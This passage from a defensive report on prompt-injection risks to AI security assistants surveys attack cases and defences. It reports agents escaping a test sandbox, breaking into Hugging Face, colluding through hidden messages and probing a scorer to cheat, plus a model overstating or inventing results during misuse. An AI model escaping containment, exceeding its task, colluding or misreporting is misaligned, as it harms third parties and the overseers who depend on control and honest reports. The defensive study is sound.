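Tenet reported an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said it had confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. If it did, that is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because real companies' agents have their own settings and permissions. But Muncaster does not report how many attempts Tenet made or how it chose its targets, so the 85% rate may not apply to other companies.

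Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with a usable reporting key. As with the company's Cloudflare figures, many of these organisations may have no agent that reads the reports. The confirmed targets amount to roughly 4% of the 2,388.

### Operators who claimed to be defenders

An attacker who is the agent's user does not need to plant text. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful.

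Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the Claude agents did not see the larger plan. The deception lasted long enough for the operators to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually exposed it.

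Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The agents therefore needed human approval for their most serious actions, but the attackers gave that approval, and an approval step protects an organisation only if an honest person controls it.

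Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and important discoveries that turned out to be public information. The operators had to check everything, as a SOC has to check its own assistant. This slowed them down, but errors usually do less harm to an attacker than to a defender, because an attacker who gets a false password can try again.

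Claude Code did not belong to any of the victims and had no permission to enter their systems, so this was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It had to find weaknesses and steal passwords like any other intruder. A SOC that secured its own assistant perfectly would still face such attacks. But a disloyal employee could make the same false claim of an authorised test to the SOC's assistant, which does have permission to enter the company's systems.

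The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. In one group of cases, criminals stole other companies' keys to paid AI services. For about three weeks, they used one of these keys without its owner's knowledge to run an AI model for attacks on other organisations, including a French retail chain.

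Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a broader picture in November. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved agent software originally written for red teams, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The centre noted that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

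### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, although nobody had directed them there. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident.

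The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. From 8 July, they exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The next day, agents used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's servers run their commands. They had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one worker (a program that processes datasets). By 13 July, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

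#### How the agents came to cooperate

OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but the agents discovered they could leave each other messages through Artifactory. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators free use of its models and could remove confidential details. The figures are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

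Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. If an agent kept working on a task it could not solve honestly, it had little left to try except cheating.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. According to METR, however, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scoring software to check whether they had found those answers honestly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

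METR's explanation seems more convincing because it is based on the agents' messages and reasoning, and because a search for solutions would not explain why agents that could already produce the answers continued. If it is correct, this kind of attack is harder to foresee, since a company might guess that agents would look for the answers to a test, but not that they would break into another company to investigate a check that did not exist.

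Agents that came across the messages adopted goals that nobody at OpenAI had given them. This was not a hijacking, because no outsider had planted text, but the effect was similar. An organisation that runs many agents therefore has to consider text that its agents write for each other, as well as text from outsiders.

#### The defenders' side

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorting through its security telemetry picked out signals that together revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the days it would have expected. It reported the incident to the police and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

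The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which looked like an attacker's because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. In 2025, attackers had passed as defenders. In both cases the model received only the request, which did not show who was making it. A stricter safeguard would have stopped more attackers but also blocked more defenders.

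OpenAI argues that its commercial products are much safer than the models it was testing. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its commercial models reduced their tendency to break into outside systems by a factor of more than 100. With the same reduction, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Those seven might never have found one another, but even one determined agent can do harm.

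OpenAI also found that auto-review, the Codex mode that Friendly Fire defeated, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI re-examined. Auto-review may be better at catching an agent that exceeds its task than one that somebody has deceived. An attack on another company is obviously outside an agent's task, while the Friendly Fire program looked like part of the review the user had requested.

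### What turns one hijacked agent into a campaign

An attacker who hijacks an agent can use it in two ways. The first is to have the agent run the attacker's program, after which the attacker can take over with any tools they like and the agent's skill no longer matters. The penetration-testing study and Friendly Fire both demonstrate this kind of attack, but both stopped at or before the point where the attacker would take over. The second way is to have the agent carry out the whole break-in, as the 2025 operators did with Claude Code. A hijacked agent could do this only with a skilled enough model, credentials, a network connection to the targets and enough time.

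#### Skill

Models' hacking skill has grown quickly. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported the first success by any model against its small, weakly defended test network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

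According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

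Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two successful models, consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%). The December test did not measure that ability because the network had no defenders, so its result may apply less to a company with an alert security operations centre.

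The institute's test does not measure hijacking at all, because the testers told the models to attack and nobody had to turn them against their owner. The chance that a hijacked agent completes a whole break-in is the product of three probabilities:

*P*(hijacked) × *P*(keeps attacking, if hijacked) × *P*(succeeds, if it keeps attacking)

The test measures only the last probability, under conditions that favour the attacker. Suppose planted text hijacks an agent in 5% of attempts, and the agent's safeguards stop nine in ten of those attacks before they finish. Even a model that always succeeds when it keeps attacking would then complete a break-in in only 0.5% of attempts. A more skilled model would raise the last probability but might also be harder to hijack, so the overall risk could rise or fall.

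A low score on such a test is not reassuring either, because a weaker model can evidently do more damage when someone else has already solved the hard part. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but at Hugging Face one of its agents ran code on a production worker by reproducing a method that another agent had found. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent got no further because Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider access.

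The software around a model also affects what an attacker can do with it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the highest possible risk score, although several low-risk users had tried more than the 30 known attack techniques it used. The group stood out because its software linked the techniques, so Claude could go from one stage to the next without waiting for instructions. An attacker might gain such software by hijacking an agent built for long security investigations, but not by hijacking a simple log-reading assistant.

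#### Credentials

Stolen or exposed credentials often matter more than advanced skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In one of the criminal cases that Anthropic investigated, the attackers used one stolen developer key to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

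The attacking agents at Hugging Face needed up to 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level access. A security assistant that runs under an administrator's account has similar access within its own company from the start, so a hijacker could skip that part of the break-in. This is a reason to worry about security assistants even if their models are not especially good at hacking.

#### Network reach

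An agent can't use credentials if it can't connect to the system that accepts them. A penetration-testing agent has to contact unfamiliar servers, and an investigation agent may be connected to every computer in the company. A code-review agent could often work without a network connection, but then it couldn't download the other software that a project needs.

OpenAI had tried to limit its agents' access by letting them install packages but not browse the internet. The agents found a way out through the internal service that supplied the packages, and some then used an account at another company to store stolen credentials and tools. A diagram of the permitted connections would have shown one harmless-looking link to that service, but not the service's flaws.

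#### Running time

The first step of a hijacking can take seconds, but a campaign takes hours or days. The espionage group's software kept track of its work over several days, so it could stop and resume. At OpenAI, agents that could reason for longer were more likely to explore their surroundings and eventually join the others. An assistant that handles one alert in a minute and then stops is much less useful to an attacker than one that runs in the background all week.

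A long campaign also gives defenders more chances to notice it, but this helps only if they then stop the agents. On 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's servers, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. The company closed the routes it knew about and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day.

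## Keeping hostile text from steering the assistant

Outsiders can exploit a security assistant if the model reads their text, is steered by it, and can cause harm through its answers or the actions it sets off. A defence can target any of these conditions. Removing outsiders' text before the model reads it eliminates the first. Labelling the text as untrusted, or training the model to resist it, makes the second less likely. Limiting what the model can answer or set off reduces the harm it can cause. Researchers have tested all these kinds of defence, but mostly against attacks that did not adapt to them.

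### Labels, word filters and fixed answers

Pandey and Bhujang tried three simple defences on GPT-4o-mini. The first, marking, puts tags around each log field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data, which works only if the model treats them that way. The second adds a word filter that blanks out phrases attackers are likely to plant, so the developer has to guess those phrases in advance. The third keeps the marking but replaces the word filter with restricted answers, so the model can only choose from a short list of labels or prewritten sentences. This assumes that planted text does its harm through what the model writes in its own words.

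| Defence | False claim of authority: attack labelled benign | Forged structure: summary corrupted | Average of all 12 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Marking | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking and word filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking and restricted answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

In the six conditions with the two effective kinds of text, the average attack success rate was 22.5% with the word filter and 23.5% with restricted answers. The last column also includes six conditions with blunt orders or fake encoding, which rarely worked anyway. Restricted answers do best in that column only because they stopped nearly all of the few blunt orders that still worked.

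When the model labelled log entries, a false claim of authority succeeded 33% of the time with restricted answers and 15% with marking alone, a gap too large to put down to chance. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction takes effect only after the model has read the claim, and they think the claim changes more decisions when the model has few answers to choose from. They call the choice binary, although their example of a restricted form includes the label "suspicious". If a form had no middle option, a model that was unsure would have to choose one label or the other, and the analyst wouldn't see that it was unsure.

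Adding the word filter raised the share of summaries corrupted by blunt orders from 5% with marking alone to 15%. The paper does not explain the increase. The filter may have blanked out some of the evidence along with the order, which would leave the model less of the attack to report. Pandey and Bhujang also give no error rates for the harmless entries, so it is unknown how often these defences cause false alarms.

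Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks. Together these layers cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. At that rate, about 216 of the 2,569 hostile entries in their benchmark would still work. A variant of the attack that they designed against filters that check each log entry separately succeeded 76.4% of the time, so at least one layer has to examine entries together.

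Instructions about the task can help more than labels on the data. When Shah told the debugging agents to report their findings and make no repairs, the share of runs in which GPT-4o tried to run the attacker's command fell from 52.5% to zero. Llama 3.3 70B still tried in 30% of runs. This approach means losing automatic repairs, and a company willing to accept that can prevent the attack more reliably by removing the tools that make them.

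### Filters that look for an attack

Several companies sell detectors that scan text for prompt injection before a model reads it. Shah passed 32 planted log texts through three detectors. Microsoft's detector and an open-source classifier each caught one, and Google's caught none. All three recognised the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Advice to run a command looks suspicious by itself but ordinary among timestamps and error codes. In response to Shah's report, Google said that ways around its safety filters were "not in scope" for its bug reward programme.

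Pasquini and colleagues had similar results with their planted misdiagnoses. Microsoft's detector and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every one, and DataSentinel, a model fine-tuned for this purpose, caught 15% of them. None of the three raised a false alarm. The detectors had learned to recognise text meant to replace the model's task, but a false explanation of a fault leaves the task unchanged.

Asking a general language model to check the text may work better. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer defence built on Wazuh, the SIEM that Cyber Sentinel used. The first layer matches fixed patterns and masks what it finds. In the second, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, checks whether an alert contains an attempt to instruct it before it analyses the alert. Of 20 planted texts, the patterns caught three and the model caught 18. One of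 the two it missed took control of the analysis.

With only 20 cases, the true detection rate for similar texts could be from about 68% to 99%. The paper reports that 17 of the 20 planted texts got through the first layer, yet it describes whatever leaves that layer as trusted data.

Gazani and colleagues also check that the model's answer is in the right format and names one of four approved actions: block an address, delete a file, stop a program or do nothing. This can stop an invented command, but not a bad choice among the four. An intruder who wants to be ignored needs the model to answer "do nothing", which passes the check.

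Gazani and colleagues suggest updating the filter with the wording of the texts it missed. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can always rephrase them.

#### Zero successes in 140 attempts

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report the best result of any filter. Their defence for the penetration-testing agent has four layers. The agent works in an isolated environment. Its web tools check and label whatever a server returns. The software refuses to save certain kinds of suspicious script. Pattern matching and an AI-based check examine the agent's input and output. None of 140 attacks succeeded, compared with 128 of 140 without the defence. The developers themselves measured an average added delay of 12.3 milliseconds and a false positive rate below 0.1%.

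The developers tested the defence on the same 14 variants of the attack that they had used to demonstrate the problem, and at least one rule looks for wording that appears in those variants. The 140 attempts were ten repeats of each variant, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence would handle a new one. Even if the developers had never seen the 14 variants before, blocking all of them would be consistent with as many as 19% of new variants getting through (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). Because the developers had seen them, the real figure could be higher. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning concede that the defence is fragile and that each new model ability may open a way around it.

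### Replacing everything an outsider wrote

AIOpsShield, the filter that Pasquini and colleagues built for repair agents, removes all text from outsiders, hostile or not, so it does not have to recognise attacks.

Before the agent goes into service, the software finds the places where visitors can enter data into the company's application. It submits a unique marker at each one and searches the telemetry for it. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider could write text that the agent would later read. A language model then writes a template for each affected kind of telemetry entry, separating the outsider's part from the rest. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

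Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the part an outsider supplied with a placeholder. For example, the username in a report of a failed login becomes "User#12". The same name always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell that one user failed to log in fifty times. The original logs stay unchanged for people to read.

AIOpsShield replaces a blunt order and a plausible lie with the same kind of placeholder, so rewording the text doesn't help an attacker. This is why it stopped every attack in the tests, including the misdiagnoses that the detectors had missed. An attacker would have to find a place that the preparation overlooked. Pasquini and colleagues think this is unlikely if the preparation is thorough, because the defender can read the application's source code and an outsider usually can't. They still recommend checking the templates by hand, and note that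 some log messages may have too little structure for a template. AIOpsShield also doesn't block text that arrives by another route, such as through a tool that someone has tampered with.

AIOpsShield made a negligible difference to the agent's performance on ordinary faults with no attack under way. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 without it. However, the test was lenient. The 36 runs covered 12 tasks, and on five of those the agent failed every time with or without the filter, so the filter could not have made those results worse. All 12 tasks involved either a wrong network port or an unregistered database user, and neither fault depends on what a visitor typed. The result might be different for, say, a booking form that crashes on names with an apostrophe, because the agent would see the crashes but the filter would hide the apostrophe.

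### When the hostile text is the evidence

AIOpsShield is built on the assumption that text from outsiders matters little for the task, but security work often consists of judging that text. The logs in Pandey and Bhujang's tests covered six kinds of attack, and replacing outsiders' text would affect each kind very differently. Nobody has tested this, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how AIOpsShield works.

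| Attack | What gives it away | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Logins with stolen passwords | Many user names tried from one address | Visible, since every name has its own placeholder |
| Scanning for weaknesses | Many requests in a short time, most of them failing | Visible |
| Data smuggled out in DNS lookups | A large number of lookups for strange names | Partly visible: the number remains, the names do not |
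| Commands aimed at a database | The words of the request | Hidden |
| Requests for files outside the website's folder | The path requested | Hidden |
| Commands aimed at the operating system | The words of the request | Hidden |

The assumption holds for alerts that depend on counting, but not for those that require reading text. It fails completely for suspicious emails and proposed code changes, because they consist of text written by an outsider.

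AIOpsShield also relies on the defender knowing in advance everything the telemetry can contain. That is realistic for one application whose source code the company owns, but a security operations centre collects logs from many manufacturers' products. Google's triage agent alone reads dozens of log types. The centre's team would have to write templates for software whose code it has never seen, and the attacker may know as much about it as the team does.

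A word filter can remove the planted words and leave the rest of a request in place, but only if it can tell those words from the attack around them. In the attacks that Pandey and Bhujang describe, both arrive in one request, often in the same field.

One compromise is to have conventional software read the text first. A SIEM rule can report that a request matched a known pattern for database attacks, and the agent receives this report without the request. The agent would know what kind of attack was suspected, but it often couldn't tell whether the match was a false alarm, and identifying false alarms is the main reason for having a triage agent.

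When Gazani and colleagues' system blocks planted text, it raises a high-priority alert that includes the sender's address, so the attempt draws attention and leaves evidence. The alert helps only when the filter recognises the text, and strangers can easily trigger high-priority alerts by planting text themselves.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "benign", and letting it advise doing nothing only if software can check the evidence. A company could also restrict that evidence to fields that outsiders can't write to, such as an entry in its own list of approved security tests. Text from outsiders could then make an event look more suspicious but never less. A false claim that the security team had approved the activity would fail because the activity would not be on the list. More alerts would stay open, since some harmless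 events have no such confirmation. Pandey and Bhujang did not test their recommendation, but it deserves a test because it keeps the evidence visible.

### Models trained to resist

Developers also train models to put their owner's instructions ahead of anything in the material they read. This works if real attacks are similar enough to those used in training. Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

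The figures below come from three outlets' reports on the cards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Claude Opus 4.8, and VentureBeat also reported on the older Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 5.

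| Model | Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen | 78.6% within 200 attempts; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Using a web browser | 31.5% per attempt; 0.5% with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026 update) | Reading emails, files, web pages and tool results | 3.77% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
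| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts |

The trend is clearly downwards. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on Gray Swan's test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in a later model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, in November, and its card includes another section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

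The rows can't be compared directly, because the companies used different attacks and a success rate per attempt isn't the same measure as a rate within 15 attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in April using only attacks it already knew, but it tested GPT-5.6 using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new ones. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, and a security assistant is exposed mainly to indirect ones.

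None of these tests involved an assistant reading security logs, and results vary greatly with the task. Even without any safeguards, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Safeguards around the model cut the rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%, so a company that uses the same model in its own software may get much less protection than the card suggests.

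A model that resists planted instructions can still do something harmful. In Shah's tests, which intercepted every command before it could take effect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the planted text in 115 of 160 runs and never issued the attacker's exact command. But in 31 runs it issued a different dangerous command. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the suspicious part of a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. A test that counts only exact obedience as a failure would record both models' behaviour as a success for the defence.

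#### What attackers who adapt do to these rates

A published attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tested. An attacker who knows the defence can look for others, so a rate measured with fixed attacks is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. Shah cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence got past all eight defences tested.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed, though by less than one might expect. The first attempt against Opus 4.6's screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, eight would have raised the success rate to 79%, but in the test it took about 200. The agent evidently resisted almost every attempt in some scenarios and failed quickly in others. A company can't tell from an average which kind of scenario its own deployment resembles.

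An attacker who can buy the same assistant can refine an attack in private, but attempts against the real system leave traces. David C advises companies to record the model's full input and output and its tool calls, because a series of failed calls may come from someone still refining an attack.

### Designs that keep text from choosing actions

The defences described so far try to prevent planted text from misleading the model. Other designs allow for the model sometimes being misled, and use the surrounding software to stop it from determining what happens next. David C considers such limits, enforced by ordinary software, more important than keeping hostile text away from the model.

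He points to CaMeL as one of the first major designs. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and can only return values, such as a date or an address, for the plan to use. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks the source of each value and checks before every tool call whether values from those sources may be used in that call. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the permission is attached to the data and the program's general authority is no longer enough.

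Suppose an assistant built this way is asked to block every address reported today, and one of the threat reports is false. The plan has two steps, search and block, and the false report cannot add a third step that unblocks the attacker's own address. But it can still supply the address of the company's payment provider. The plan will then block that address unless someone has already written a rule against it, such as one requiring a second source to confirm any address from an open feed.

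Alert triage is harder to protect. The plan might be to fetch the alert, have the second model judge the evidence, and close the alert if the verdict is "benign". Planted text could not make this assistant copy out a database or switch off a scanner, because neither is in the plan. It could still change the verdict to "benign", which would make the assistant close the alert. The design therefore offers strong protection against attacks carried out through the assistant, some against disruption of the defences, and little against false information.

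An investigation is also difficult to plan before anyone has read the evidence, because each finding determines where to look next. Pasquini and colleagues make this objection, arguing that defences based on fixed policies or expected behaviour do not carry over easily to loosely defined, multi-stage work such as incident response. A planner that can revise its plan after reading the logs can follow the evidence, but then the logs influence the plan again.

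In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CaMeL, described several architectures for different situations. Gazani and colleagues mention ACE, a system by Li and colleagues that also completes its plan before carrying it out, but object that designs of this kind are too slow and expensive for the volume of raw logs in a SIEM. They give no timings. A company could reduce the cost by using such a design only for alerts, which are far fewer than log entries.

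### Whether a complete cure is possible

In a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubted that prompt injection could ever be fully prevented. He advised organisations to treat it as a permanent risk, to be wary of any product that claims to stop it, and to consider not using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission the same month.

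The later finding that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios does not contradict him. If the scenarios were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The scenarios also did not involve security work. Even a very low success rate is not the guarantee that programmers have against SQL injection.

Developers can take a long time to adopt even a complete fix. SQL injection has one, but David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the flaw was first described, because developers had built databases into most websites before they learned to protect them. He fears that companies are now building language models into their software in the same way.

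## How much authority to give the assistant

No filter, training method or design reliably stops hostile text from misleading a security assistant, so an organisation also has to decide how much harm a misled assistant could do, mainly by choosing its authority level. The table shows the worst plausible outcome of each harm at each level, assuming the attacker's text works and everyone involved believes the assistant.

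| Authority level | False information | Weakened or disrupted defence | Attack through the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | An analyst dismisses a real attack or investigates the wrong machine | The assistant stops analysing the attacker's activity, and nobody else looks at it | Company data leaves through a lookup or a link in an answer |
| Recommend | An analyst believes a false diagnosis that comes with a harmful repair | A person makes the harmful change by hand | Data leaves in the same way; a person may also run the attacker's program with their own access |
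| Act after approval | A reviewer believes a false explanation for a harmful action | The approved change opens a hole or locks out staff | The approved command runs the attacker's program with the assistant's permissions |
| Act alone | The assistant reports a problem as solved, and nobody checks | Protections fail across the company before anyone notices | The attacker uses the assistant's credentials for a whole break-in |

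The false information column changes least from top to bottom, because even a read-only assistant can hide an attack very well if people believe it. The risks in the other two columns are much worse in the last row, where the attacker no longer needs a person to make a mistake. Reducing an assistant's authority therefore protects strongly against attacks but only weakly against false information.

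An assistant's level depends on its tools, not on the task its user intends. In the Friendly Fire attack, the user wanted only a code review, but the agents belonged in the bottom row because they could run commands without approval.

### Restrictions that hold when the model is wrong

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives an example of an agent with broader permissions than it needs. An organisation lets an agent that installs security patches write to any file on its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys evidence. Without write access to the logs, it could not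 have changed them, however the insider worded the request.

Permissions tend to grow because broad access is easier to grant at first and nobody reviews it later. In another of the guidance's examples, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The guidance recommends checking permissions at every request and issuing credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them. The option to run Microsoft's triage agent with all of a user account's permissions is convenient but hard to reconcile with least privilege.

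Each agent also needs its own identity and keys. Investigators can then see whether a person or an agent made a change, and the security team can shut down one agent without locking out an analyst. A separate identity makes a hijacking easier to trace and stop, though it doesn't prevent one. Elastic's AlertZero logs approved actions as the analyst's own, which loses part of this benefit.

Blocking outbound connections makes theft and remote control harder, because an attacker has to send stolen data out of the network and the attacker's program usually has to contact its owner. An agent that sorts alerts may need only the SIEM and a few threat intelligence services, so a firewall can block all other connections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where such a rule would have helped even though no attacker was involved. When a report failed to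 upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it. Even a short list of permitted destinations can include a route for escape, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped through a package service.

Reversible actions limit the damage from mistakes that someone notices. A team can reconnect an isolated laptop in a minute, but it can't take back a copied customer database. A wrongly closed alert is easy to reopen but hard to notice, so closing alerts needs a second safeguard, such as a person who regularly checks a random sample of them. Blocks can be set to expire, for example after an hour, unless a person renews them. An attacker who tricks the assistant into blocking the company's own staff then causes at most an hour's disruption, unless the attacker can repeat the trick.

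Some decisions don't need a model's judgement. Elastic's fixed database queries can close an alert about a known company device, and a false explanation in a log entry won't change the result. Fixed functions can also limit an agent that does use judgement. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for a university's SOC. It chooses what to look up next, but only from a preset list of functions, and software checks the form of each request. All the functions are read-only, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. The assistant's report can still mislead the analyst who reads it.

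### When one agent trusts another

Dividing work between agents can limit each agent's permissions. For example, one agent can read the logs but not change anything, while another can change settings but never sees the attacker's text. However, the attacker still determines the change if the second agent does whatever the first recommends. The Australian guidance warns that if Agent A fully trusts Agent B, a compromise of B can also affect A.

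Suppose planted text misleads the reading agent in 10% of cases. An acting agent that follows every recommendation will then make a harmful change in 10% of cases. If it checks each recommendation against the original evidence and misses one bad recommendation in five, the rate falls to 2%, provided the two agents' errors are independent. They often won't be, because the same text may mislead two agents built on the same model, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

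A handoff can also remove the signs that a request is suspect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one Claude agent delegates a task to another, the instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so a check of only the second agent's work would treat the task as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handoff, while it can still be recognised as the first agent's idea. It checks again when the results come back, in case planted text misled the second agent, but this check only adds a warning.

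A reviewing agent is more useful if it starts with a fresh context. Tsegai and colleagues found that reviewing a verdict in the same context that produced it could introduce new errors. Their improved system reviews verdicts in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. They still present it as support for analysts and recommend that people review high-impact decisions, because hostile or incomplete evidence could still mislead the system.

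When an acting agent can't examine the evidence, ordinary software can limit the instructions the agent accepts. The software might allow only a machine's name and one of three permitted actions, and refuse any machine on a list of critical servers. An attacker could still choose a target among the less important machines, but couldn't invent a new action.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

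Human approval protects an organisation only if the reviewer can recognise a bad action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a known obstacle, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The report notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission).

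The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' invented facts. Most wanted to keep a human in the loop. One argued for tuning models to err towards false alarms, because an analyst can discard those, whereas a missed attack may do far more harm.

#### A trial with 167 analysts

The best evidence on omission comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, and 56 saw its verdicts and explanations. Another 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know an agent was involved.

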